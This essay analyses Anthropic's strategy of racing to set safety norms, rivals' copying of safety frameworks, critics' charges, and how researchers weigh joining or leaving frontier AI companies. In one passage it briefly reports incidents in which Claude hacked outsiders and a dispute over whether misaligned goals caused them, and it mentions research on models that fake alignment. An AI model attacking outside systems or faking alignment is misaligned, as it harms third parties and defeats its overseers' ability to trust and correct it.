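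In his notes on Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak complains that the essay never explains why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He also complains that it doesn't address the strong incentives to accelerate that the company's founders, funders and employees would face. Amodei's account of recruitment partly answers the first complaint, but not the second.

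### What rivals have copied

Published safety frameworks are the best-known case. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its own framework that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

The order fits Amodei's account but doesn't prove it. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post, points out that pressure from regulators could also have made the companies' policies alike. The British government did ask leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. This pressure could easily explain Meta's timing. It explains less about OpenAI, which published a detailed framework well before the Seoul promise.

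In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum user CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Companies can copy exceptions as well as safeguards. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy contained a clause about less careful rivals, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. Nobody has shown that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic, but the evidence is much the same as for the frameworks themselves, so anyone who credits Anthropic with the frameworks should at least suspect that it helped spread the exceptions too. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, which weakened the leading example of these frameworks after others had copied it.

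A law can prevent this kind of backsliding. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in getting it passed, when AI regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. Legislators probably found it easier to require frameworks because the largest companies already had them. If so, the law is the most valuable result of the race to the top, because a company can't drop a legal duty when its rivals get close.

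Max Tegmark told Axios that the AI companies are themselves to blame for the race, and that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Without a law, the method does not constrain developers that don't care about their reputation for safety. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Holding Mythos back gave the partners who worked on cyber defence a few months' head start, but it could not prevent another developer from building a similar model.

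### What one more strong competitor does

Critics argue that Anthropic makes everyone else go faster. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly. Mowshowitz describes two races at once, with Anthropic's rivals following it towards safer practices but also towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

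A strong new competitor also shortens the lead that a careful developer could use for safety work. The blogger Scott Alexander considers such a lead essential if governments never agree on a pause. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), he describes a fallback in which the developers that take alignment seriously get ahead, stop just before superintelligence, and use their lead to do alignment research with the best models available. He says the plan would be dangerous, but that it is hard to think of a better one for that situation.

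This is a modern version of the founding argument, and it gives a careful company a reason to be well ahead rather than just in the race. If all the careful developers dropped out, nobody could carry out the plan. But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when the plan is needed. Two careful companies could pool their lead over the rest, though they would have to trust each other enough to stop together.

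Anthropic also draws money into AI. Its IPO on 19 November 2026 was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Karpf notes that the company had been promoting a $30 trillion estimate of its addressable market. Without Anthropic, some of the money would presumably have gone to other developers. But by making frontier AI look so profitable, Anthropic probably also persuades people to invest in its rivals.

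The effect on talent is harder to judge. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Some of them might never have helped to build frontier models for a company they considered careless. But several founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and if they had stayed, OpenAI would have been stronger and had one fewer serious rival.

### Whether Anthropic sped up its rivals

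Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the summer of 2026, describes how the company's strategy changed in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). By this account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the account of the early years is second-hand, but it fits what the company did. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

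Anthropic is hard to blame for the rush that followed ChatGPT, since OpenAI started it before Claude was released. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it beat GPT-4 on a range of tests. Forum users argued about whether this broke with its early stance. Some thought that slightly better scores, a year after GPT-4 appeared, would hardly speed anyone up. Others replied that rivals would respond to the impression that Anthropic was ahead, regardless of what the scores showed.

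The case that Anthropic sped up AI programming tools is stronger, and these tools matter because developers use them to build the next models. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which lets a model work directly on a programmer's files. OpenAI released a similar tool two months later, and Google did two months after that. Both may have been planning one anyway, but the same doubt applies to the safety frameworks. Anyone who takes quick imitation as evidence that Anthropic made its rivals safer has to accept it here as evidence that Anthropic sped them up.

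By 2026 Anthropic no longer held its early stance. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine complaints, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute, its in-house chip design team, and its heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing.

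He also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a real commercial cost, including strict filters on biology, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and delaying Mythos, which he thinks used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The delay to Mythos also may not have slowed Anthropic's own research.

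None of this shows how much later the present models would have arrived without Anthropic. Its early releases probably made little difference, but its products since 2025 have probably made rivals move faster. Nobody knows whether the overall effect was to bring the present models forward by weeks or by a year.

Zarkesh thinks good intentions helped cause the change. If employees believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. Greed could produce the same behaviour, but people inside a company are more likely to notice it and object.

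### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It also says that the company uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject the company's attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

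More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the founder of PauseAI and, more surprisingly, Guillaume Verdon of e/acc. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. Verdon and PauseAI would be unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The signatures show wide distrust of the company's power, but not a shared view of whether careful developers should take part in the race.

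In *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the centre's supporting charges are that Anthropic

- presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it;
- dropped its unilateral commitments to pause; and
- lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The conflict described in the first charge is real, though Anthropic disclosed the danger to investors in its prospectus, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The second charge is accurate, but the statement says Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair in the case of the February change. The company announced that change and explained it at length.

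The third is partly right. Anthropic's work on SB 53 counts against it, but a draft federal bill that the company had been sharing with Congress, leaked in October, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin also complained of a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company later retreated from the letter, but evidently a company that governments listen to can mislead them as well as inform them. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled both the letter and the bill better, and in November he came out against broad limits on state laws.

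Anthropic gave its general defence in Nolan's article, ten days after the statement. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision and had tried to show that it was possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". In September, when departing researcher Jacob Coxon made a similar accusation, Anthropic had told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

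Both sides could be right. A company can have the best safeguards in its industry and still be unsafe, and the founding argument requires only that the world is safer with the company than without it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That could be true even of the most careful developer, if it was also the most likely to build superintelligence first. Suppose Anthropic had a 50% chance of being first and a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it was, while four rivals split the other 50% equally and each had a 20% risk. Anthropic would account for 5 percentage points of the total risk and each rival for 2.5, but the total would be 15%, compared with 20% if only the rivals were racing.

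### What would have to be true

That example assumes Anthropic makes nobody else faster or more careful. To see how much these effects matter, suppose instead that all five developers are equally likely to be first. Adding the careful one lowers the risk only from 20% to 18%, because one of the other four will probably be first. Now suppose its presence also brings superintelligence forward by six months, leaving six months less for safety research. The table shows the resulting risk.

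| What rivals do | If research cuts risk by 10% a year | If research halves risk every year |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nothing | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Copy enough to cut their own risk from 20% to 15% | 14.8% | 19.8% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the founding argument is weakest for people who expect the most from extra time. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two put him closer to the right-hand column. In that column, a careful company that brings AI forward by six months does serious harm unless its rivals copy much of what it does, and even then the good it does barely offsets the harm. Someone who expects slow progress on safety can justify taking part more easily, but has less reason to think that any developer will succeed.

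The argument also assumes that Anthropic will stay more careful than its competitors when care puts it at a serious disadvantage. In most recorded cases of restraint, developers lost revenue or a few months, and in none did a company have to let a rival reach superintelligence first. If Anthropic acted like its competitors when faced with that choice, its earlier care would have helped mainly through whatever they had learned from it.

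The case for taking part also requires that staying out would achieve little. Alexander thinks a careful company that stopped alone would give up its chance to use a lead well and barely raise the chance of a global pause. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signer of the statement, is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it worse. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By that standard, a company that says it is trapped in a race should campaign harder than anyone for a way out. Amodei's proposals for a speed limit are a start, though Soares does not think Anthropic is living up to the views its leaders express.

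Finally, the company needs a good reason to lead the race instead of staying close behind. According to Calvin, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A footnote in Amodei's essay contradicts this. It says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though he says he has learned repeatedly that it works far better at the frontier. But the best-documented case of rivals following Anthropic is the safety frameworks, which began to spread in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything Anthropic had released. That supports staying close enough to the frontier to study strong models and be taken seriously, which was roughly Anthropic's early strategy, but it is a much weaker reason to push the frontier forward.

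## How individuals decide whether to join

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they take a job and what would have happened otherwise. This can differ from the company's impact, so a person could do harm by working at Anthropic even if they think it makes the world safer, or do good there even if they think it makes the world more dangerous. Amodei writes that long before Anthropic existed, he was unsure whether to work on AI at all. He decided to partly because he thought the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. That is a reason for a new recruit to join only if they would make different choices from whoever would otherwise have got the job.

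### The terms of the decision

A year's work at a frontier developer can do good or harm through

- safety work that nobody would otherwise have done;
- added speed, which leaves everyone less time to prepare;
- influence on the company's decisions;
- what the person learns and can use later;
- pay that the person gives away; and
- the effect on the person's own judgement and freedom to speak, which is usually bad.

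The person should then compare the total with what they could achieve in the best job available elsewhere.

Replaceability is the share of a person's work that somebody else would have done if that person had turned the job down. If it is 90%, taking the job adds only a tenth of the work. People usually bring this up to excuse harmful work, but it reduces what a person adds through good work by the same proportion. A safety researcher hired over an equally good candidate adds very little safety research.

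*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that "someone else would take the job anyway" is a weak excuse. A company offers the job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so its first choice will probably get more done than the runner-up would have. High pay and quick hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent, in which case another recruit adds to the total. The runner-up will also work somewhere else, perhaps for a rival developer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises engineers never to take these jobs, points out that the excuse depends on the engineer not being too good at the work.

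80,000 Hours also quotes an anonymous adviser who thinks that one more capabilities researcher hardly matters. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would add only one part in 6,000. In a field of that size, one person's share of a year's progress would be about an hour and a half.

### A worked example

How much harm it does to speed up AI by an hour and a half depends on how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 20%. If research cuts it by a tenth each year, losing a month of research leaves it about 0.17 percentage points higher. If research halves it each year, losing a month leaves it 1.1 points higher. Speeding up AI by an hour therefore raises the chance of catastrophe by about 2.4 in a million in the first case and 15 in a million in the second.

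In this example, a safety researcher and a capabilities engineer each have an offer from the same developer. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the engineer's hour and a half.

| Effect of one year's work | Safety researcher | Capabilities engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | +20 units | 0 |
| Added speed | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Influence on decisions | +1 | +1 |
| Learning | +2 | +2 |
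| Pay given away | +1 | +2 |
| Judgement and freedom to speak | −2 | −2 |
| Best outside job, for comparison | +6 | +1 |

The researcher adds some speed because well-behaved models are more useful and attract more investment. If *q* is replaceability, then

gain from joining = (1 − *q*) × (safety work − hours × harm per hour) + other effects − outside job

For simplicity, *q* applies only to the safety work and the speed. The next table shows the gain in units. A negative number means the person should take the outside job.

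| Replaceability | Researcher, an hour costs 2.4 | Researcher, an hour costs 15 | Engineer, an hour costs 2.4 | Engineer, an hour costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.0 | 6.0 | −0.9 | −16.0 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −7.0 |
| 90% | −2.1 | −2.8 | 1.6 | −0.3 |

The quality of the replacement matters most to the researcher's decision. The researcher should join if replaceability is below 68% and stay out if it is above 79%, whichever figure for the harm of speed is right. Between 68% and 79%, the decision depends on that figure.

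The harm done by an hour of work matters over a much wider range of replaceability for the engineer, from 44% to 91%. Below that range the engineer should stay out, and above it the engineer should join. At 90% replaceability and the lower harm level, the engineer should take the job and the researcher should refuse it. The engineer would be learning and donating money while doing work that would mostly have happened anyway. The researcher would be giving up a useful outside job to do research that somebody else would have done nearly as well.

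In this example, one part in 6,000 is also less reassuring than it sounds. With eight billion people alive, one unit is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths. Even at the lower figure, the engineer's hour and a half amounts to 3.6 units, or about 29,000 expected deaths, and 90% replaceability would still leave nearly 3,000. The anonymous adviser believes that speeding AI up today reduces safety only a little and could give that as an answer, but the argument would then depend on that belief rather than on the size of the field.

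An accelerationist would also count a benefit from speed. If superintelligence ended death on the day it arrived, bringing it forward by an hour would save about 7,000 lives, or 0.9 units. Speed would then do good overall if bringing it forward by a month raised the chance of catastrophe by less than about 0.065 percentage points. On this view, an engineer who is harder to replace would do more good by joining, because their work would speed up progress more.

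### What the sum leaves out

It is often hard to tell safety work from work that speeds up AI. Training on human feedback is the standard example, since it made language models better behaved but also turned them into products people wanted to use. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* similarly argues that developers can use tests for dangerous capabilities as targets for improvement, and that research into how networks work inside could show how to make them more efficient. If the researcher in the example added three hours of speedup instead of half an hour, the work would do more harm than good at the higher figure, with 45 units of harm against 20 of benefit.

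The same essay argues that most safety work at AI developers "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems. A researcher who does honest, useful work may still make the company look more responsible than it is, though nobody knows how to measure this effect.

The sum also treats harm a person does as no worse than the same harm done by a replacement, which many people reject. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. George would accept if he only added up the consequences, but Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions. 80,000 Hours similarly sees a strong common-sense case against doing work that one believes is harmful, even if someone else would do it anyway.

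Replaceability can also mislead people who all reason in the same way. If twenty qualified applicants compete for ten jobs, each can truthfully say that one refusal would change nothing, because someone else would fill the place. But if fifteen refused, five jobs would stay empty. An applicant whose choice is likely to match or influence other people's should think about the effect of the whole group.

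### People who joined or stayed

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying whether AI could destroy humanity, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025. When he announced the move, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

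He joined Anthropic because it wanted help deciding what character and values its models should have, and he thought his background in philosophy suited him to the work. He guessed that the company did more good than harm, but did not think his decision depended on that. He reasoned that employees by default strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but that some people's work pushes hard enough in a better direction to outweigh this. He gave Hubinger as one example.

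Carlsmith took seriously the objection that he might be working on the wrong problem. A good description of how a model should behave does little if developers can't make the model follow it, and he suspected that most of the danger comes from models that don't behave as developers specify. He was also unsure whether he could do more good elsewhere, and worried that Anthropic already employed too many of the people who work on safety. He later helped write the constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026.

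He took precautions that other recruits could copy. Before he started, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his work there. He could publish anything else freely, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed with the company and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. If he could no longer write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to go.

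Hubinger's case for staying is shorter: he believes Anthropic is trying its best. That is a weak argument on its own, since a company can try its best and still make things worse. A better argument is that he leads research on the problem he fears most and can criticise the company publicly while doing so. His confirmation of Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe carried weight partly because he still worked there.

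### People who left

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI stopped using these agreements after a public outcry over the journalist Kelsey Piper's report on them in Vox, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. He then founded the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

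Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Several senior colleagues left at about the same time, reportedly because the team had never received the 20% of OpenAI's compute the company had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and was still there in July 2026, when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. His move strengthened Anthropic's safety research but weakened OpenAI's, so its overall effect depends on how much more he could do in the new job.

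In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work there and felt he had achieved what he hoped to. He was worried about AI, bioterrorism and other connected crises.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September had far more impact. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were locked in a race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also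 thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping people justify going on. He said other researchers should not use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down, directly rejecting replaceability as an excuse.

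Coxon and Hubinger broadly agree about the danger, but Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and Hubinger on alignment research, which is supposed to make them safer. In the worked example, the same beliefs about risk can justify the engineer staying out and the researcher joining. Both men could therefore have made the right choice, although Coxon also objected to the whole race, not just to his part in it.

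### What Coxon's departure changed

Anthropic could presumably find another pretraining researcher, so most of the effect of Coxon's leaving came from what he said. His post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Leike's had reached about six million views and Sharma's about one million. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

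Politicians also responded within about two days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI. No American or British law on the speed of AI development had followed by December.

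Coxon's influence is hard to separate from the other events of that week. Pachocki had published his own warning two days earlier, and Amodei's call for pacing appeared four days later. Amodei's remedy also differed from Coxon's, since he wanted development to continue more slowly, while Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. Lichtenberg points out that previous warnings from more senior people had much less effect, and attributes some of the difference to timing. The public had turned against data centres during 2026, and beliefs can spread simply because people keep hearing them. So we can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was more likely to be right than the people who had left before him.

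Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon gave no documents or examples and named no project that anyone could stop. She quotes another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who says Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing the companies had kept private. Still, she thinks his vagueness may have made it easier for other researchers to speak without having to prove everything.

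Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon was leaning towards independent commentary like the AI Futures Project's scenarios, or possibly a job with an auditing or transparency body. Kokotajlo had already shown that a former employee could build an influential organisation this way. But an employee can resign publicly only once, and the next person to do so may get less attention.

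### Shares and judgement

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares, which employees receive gradually if they stay. This gives them a financial reason not to leave, known as "golden handcuffs". Coxon said Anthropic employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left after four months. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he was criticising just as strongly.

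Shares can also affect the judgement of people who stay. Suppose an employee who owns $3 million of the company's shares has to decide whether a model is safe to release. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost that employee $300,000. When Carlsmith announced his move, a critic objected that anyone assessing a model's safety should not stand to lose huge sums by finding a problem. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real, but planned to keep his shares for the time being because they could help his family, his independence and the causes he might give to. He planned to reconsider later.

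Employees who promise to give the money away still have a conflict of interest. Someone who plans to donate $3 million in shares also wants the price to stay high, and may find that motive easier to defend than greed. Anthropic has encouraged such gifts. According to one employee, it adds three shares for each one that early staff donate, up to half of their holding, and matches later staff one for one, up to a quarter. Matching makes the donations larger, but it also gives donors more reason to want the company to succeed.

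Some Anthropic employees think that friends, status and a sense of being on the inside distort people's views more than money does. If they are right, refusing shares in the company would not be enough, and employees would also need friends whose income does not depend on AI. 80,000 Hours recommends having friends outside the company as well as savings.

### Contracts and whistleblowing

The exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024 had even stopped former employees from admitting that the agreements existed. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, but said in 2024 that it had stopped doing so and would not enforce existing clauses. In 2026 Coxon and Zarkesh publicly criticised Anthropic soon after leaving. That suggests former employees can now share their opinions fairly freely, though companies could still find less obvious ways to press people to keep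 quiet.

Publishing confidential information is different from voicing an opinion. An employee who published internal emails, as Forlini wanted, could face dismissal or a lawsuit. Confidentiality agreements can also stop researchers from taking a useful alignment idea to another organisation. Anyone considering a job should therefore ask to see the exit terms as well as the offer, and find out what the company will let them publish.

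Legal protection for whistleblowers is limited. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a substantial danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining engineer who noticed the same danger might not qualify under that provision, and would then have to rely on more general protections.

A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people. Its text lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Chuck Grassley. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning about an AI safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. If the company punished them, they could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill,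 partly because restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements may deter people from coming forward. But the bill had been in another Senate committee since May 2025 and was still there in June 2026.

Even with legal protection, an employee who joins in order to raise the alarm may never get a good chance. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives three reasons:

- Companies can reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a newcomer may not see the danger.
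- A known whistleblower will probably lose access to sensitive work, so the plan can be used only once.
- There may be no single moment at which the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, and someone who waits for unmistakable evidence may wait too long.

These are good reasons not to join mainly to blow the whistle, but weaker reasons for a senior safety researcher to leave, since that person may already have the access a newcomer lacks.

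### Career advice and its critics

80,000 Hours favours jobs at AI companies in safety research, policy and security for people who suit them, because these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that does harm overall. For example, stopping thieves from stealing a powerful model is probably useful whether or not the company acts responsibly. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid most other jobs at these companies, including capabilities research, sales and fundraising, unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

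The group tells applicants to judge a company by what it spends and gives up rather than by what its staff say, since people who believe in a company are more likely to work there. It also warns them to watch for changes in their role, because some companies have suggested that applicants for safety jobs apply for other jobs instead. Someone could accept the researcher's job in the worked example and end up doing the engineer's.

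Some of the advice is out of date. 80,000 Hours last revised it substantially in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The article describes work done after pretraining as less likely to speed up powerful AI. Since then, one kind of that work, training models to reason and act as agents, has become a major source of progress. An engineer who relied on the article's distinction today could speed up AI much more than they expect.

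80,000 Hours is steering more people towards AI in general. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), it announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because recent AI progress had made work on AI relatively more important. It also discloses a connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. This connection is relevant to weighing the case for joining, though it does not show that the advice is wrong.

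Some critics want 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, and a few want it to drop Anthropic's listings too. They argue that the listings give reckless companies free recruiting help, and that many applicants don't know the companies' history. 80,000 Hours has added notes to the listings but still advertises selected safety and security roles.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* rejects even those roles. It argues that no newcomer can slow a developer from within, because the most reckless company sets the pace and many of OpenAI's careful employees have already tried and left. It adds that anyone good enough for a frontier developer's research team can do high-quality research elsewhere, so they don't need the job for the experience.

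The argument is convincing against joining a company to change its overall strategy or taking a capabilities job just to learn. It is less convincing against doing safety research that needs a company's unreleased models, which outsiders often can't study. The essay credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety work, including research on models that pretend to be aligned, but objects that far too little effort goes into such work compared with capabilities. That is a good criticism of the companies, but it doesn't show that one more safety researcher makes things worse.

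### What outsiders can do that insiders can't

People who decide against working for a developer have several other ways to influence AI:

| Route | What it allows | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Making rules that bind every developer and demanding information from them | Political support, and staff whom companies would pay far more |
| Independent evaluation | Comparing developers and publishing unwelcome results without owning their shares | Access that companies can restrict unless the law requires it |
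| Academia | Choosing questions that no product needs, publishing the answers and training new researchers | Models that outsiders can study, and much less compute |
| Journalism | Publishing what a company wants to hide and protecting the people who reveal it | Insiders who are willing to talk |
| Campaigning | Calling for a halt, organising voters and going to court | Public attention, and evidence that other people have gathered |

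80,000 Hours recommends working at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, think tanks and university groups. It says governments struggle to recruit because they can't match AI companies' pay. Someone who can accept a lower salary can therefore make more of a difference there, because the next-best candidate may be much weaker. If two people are equally productive, but a replacement would have achieved 20% of what the first does and 90% of what the second does, the first adds eight times as much.

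The group's list leaves out journalism and campaigning, although both can do things that a technical job cannot. Vox's reporting, together with Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, ended OpenAI's exit agreements after employees had failed to do so from inside. Campaigners can also demand a complete stop, which would be awkward for someone employed to help train the next model. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* considers policy work especially urgent, because many politicians are more worried than they admit, and a crisis could suddenly make them willing to act. They would then need detailed proposals prepared in advance.

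Most of these routes work better when insiders cooperate. Evaluators need access, journalists need sources, and officials need people who can explain what a company is doing. Working at an AI company for a few years can also make someone a more credible critic later, as it did for Kokotajlo. But governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire anyone who still owns a developer's shares, so an employee who hopes to work for one should plan how to sell or give up the shares before applying.
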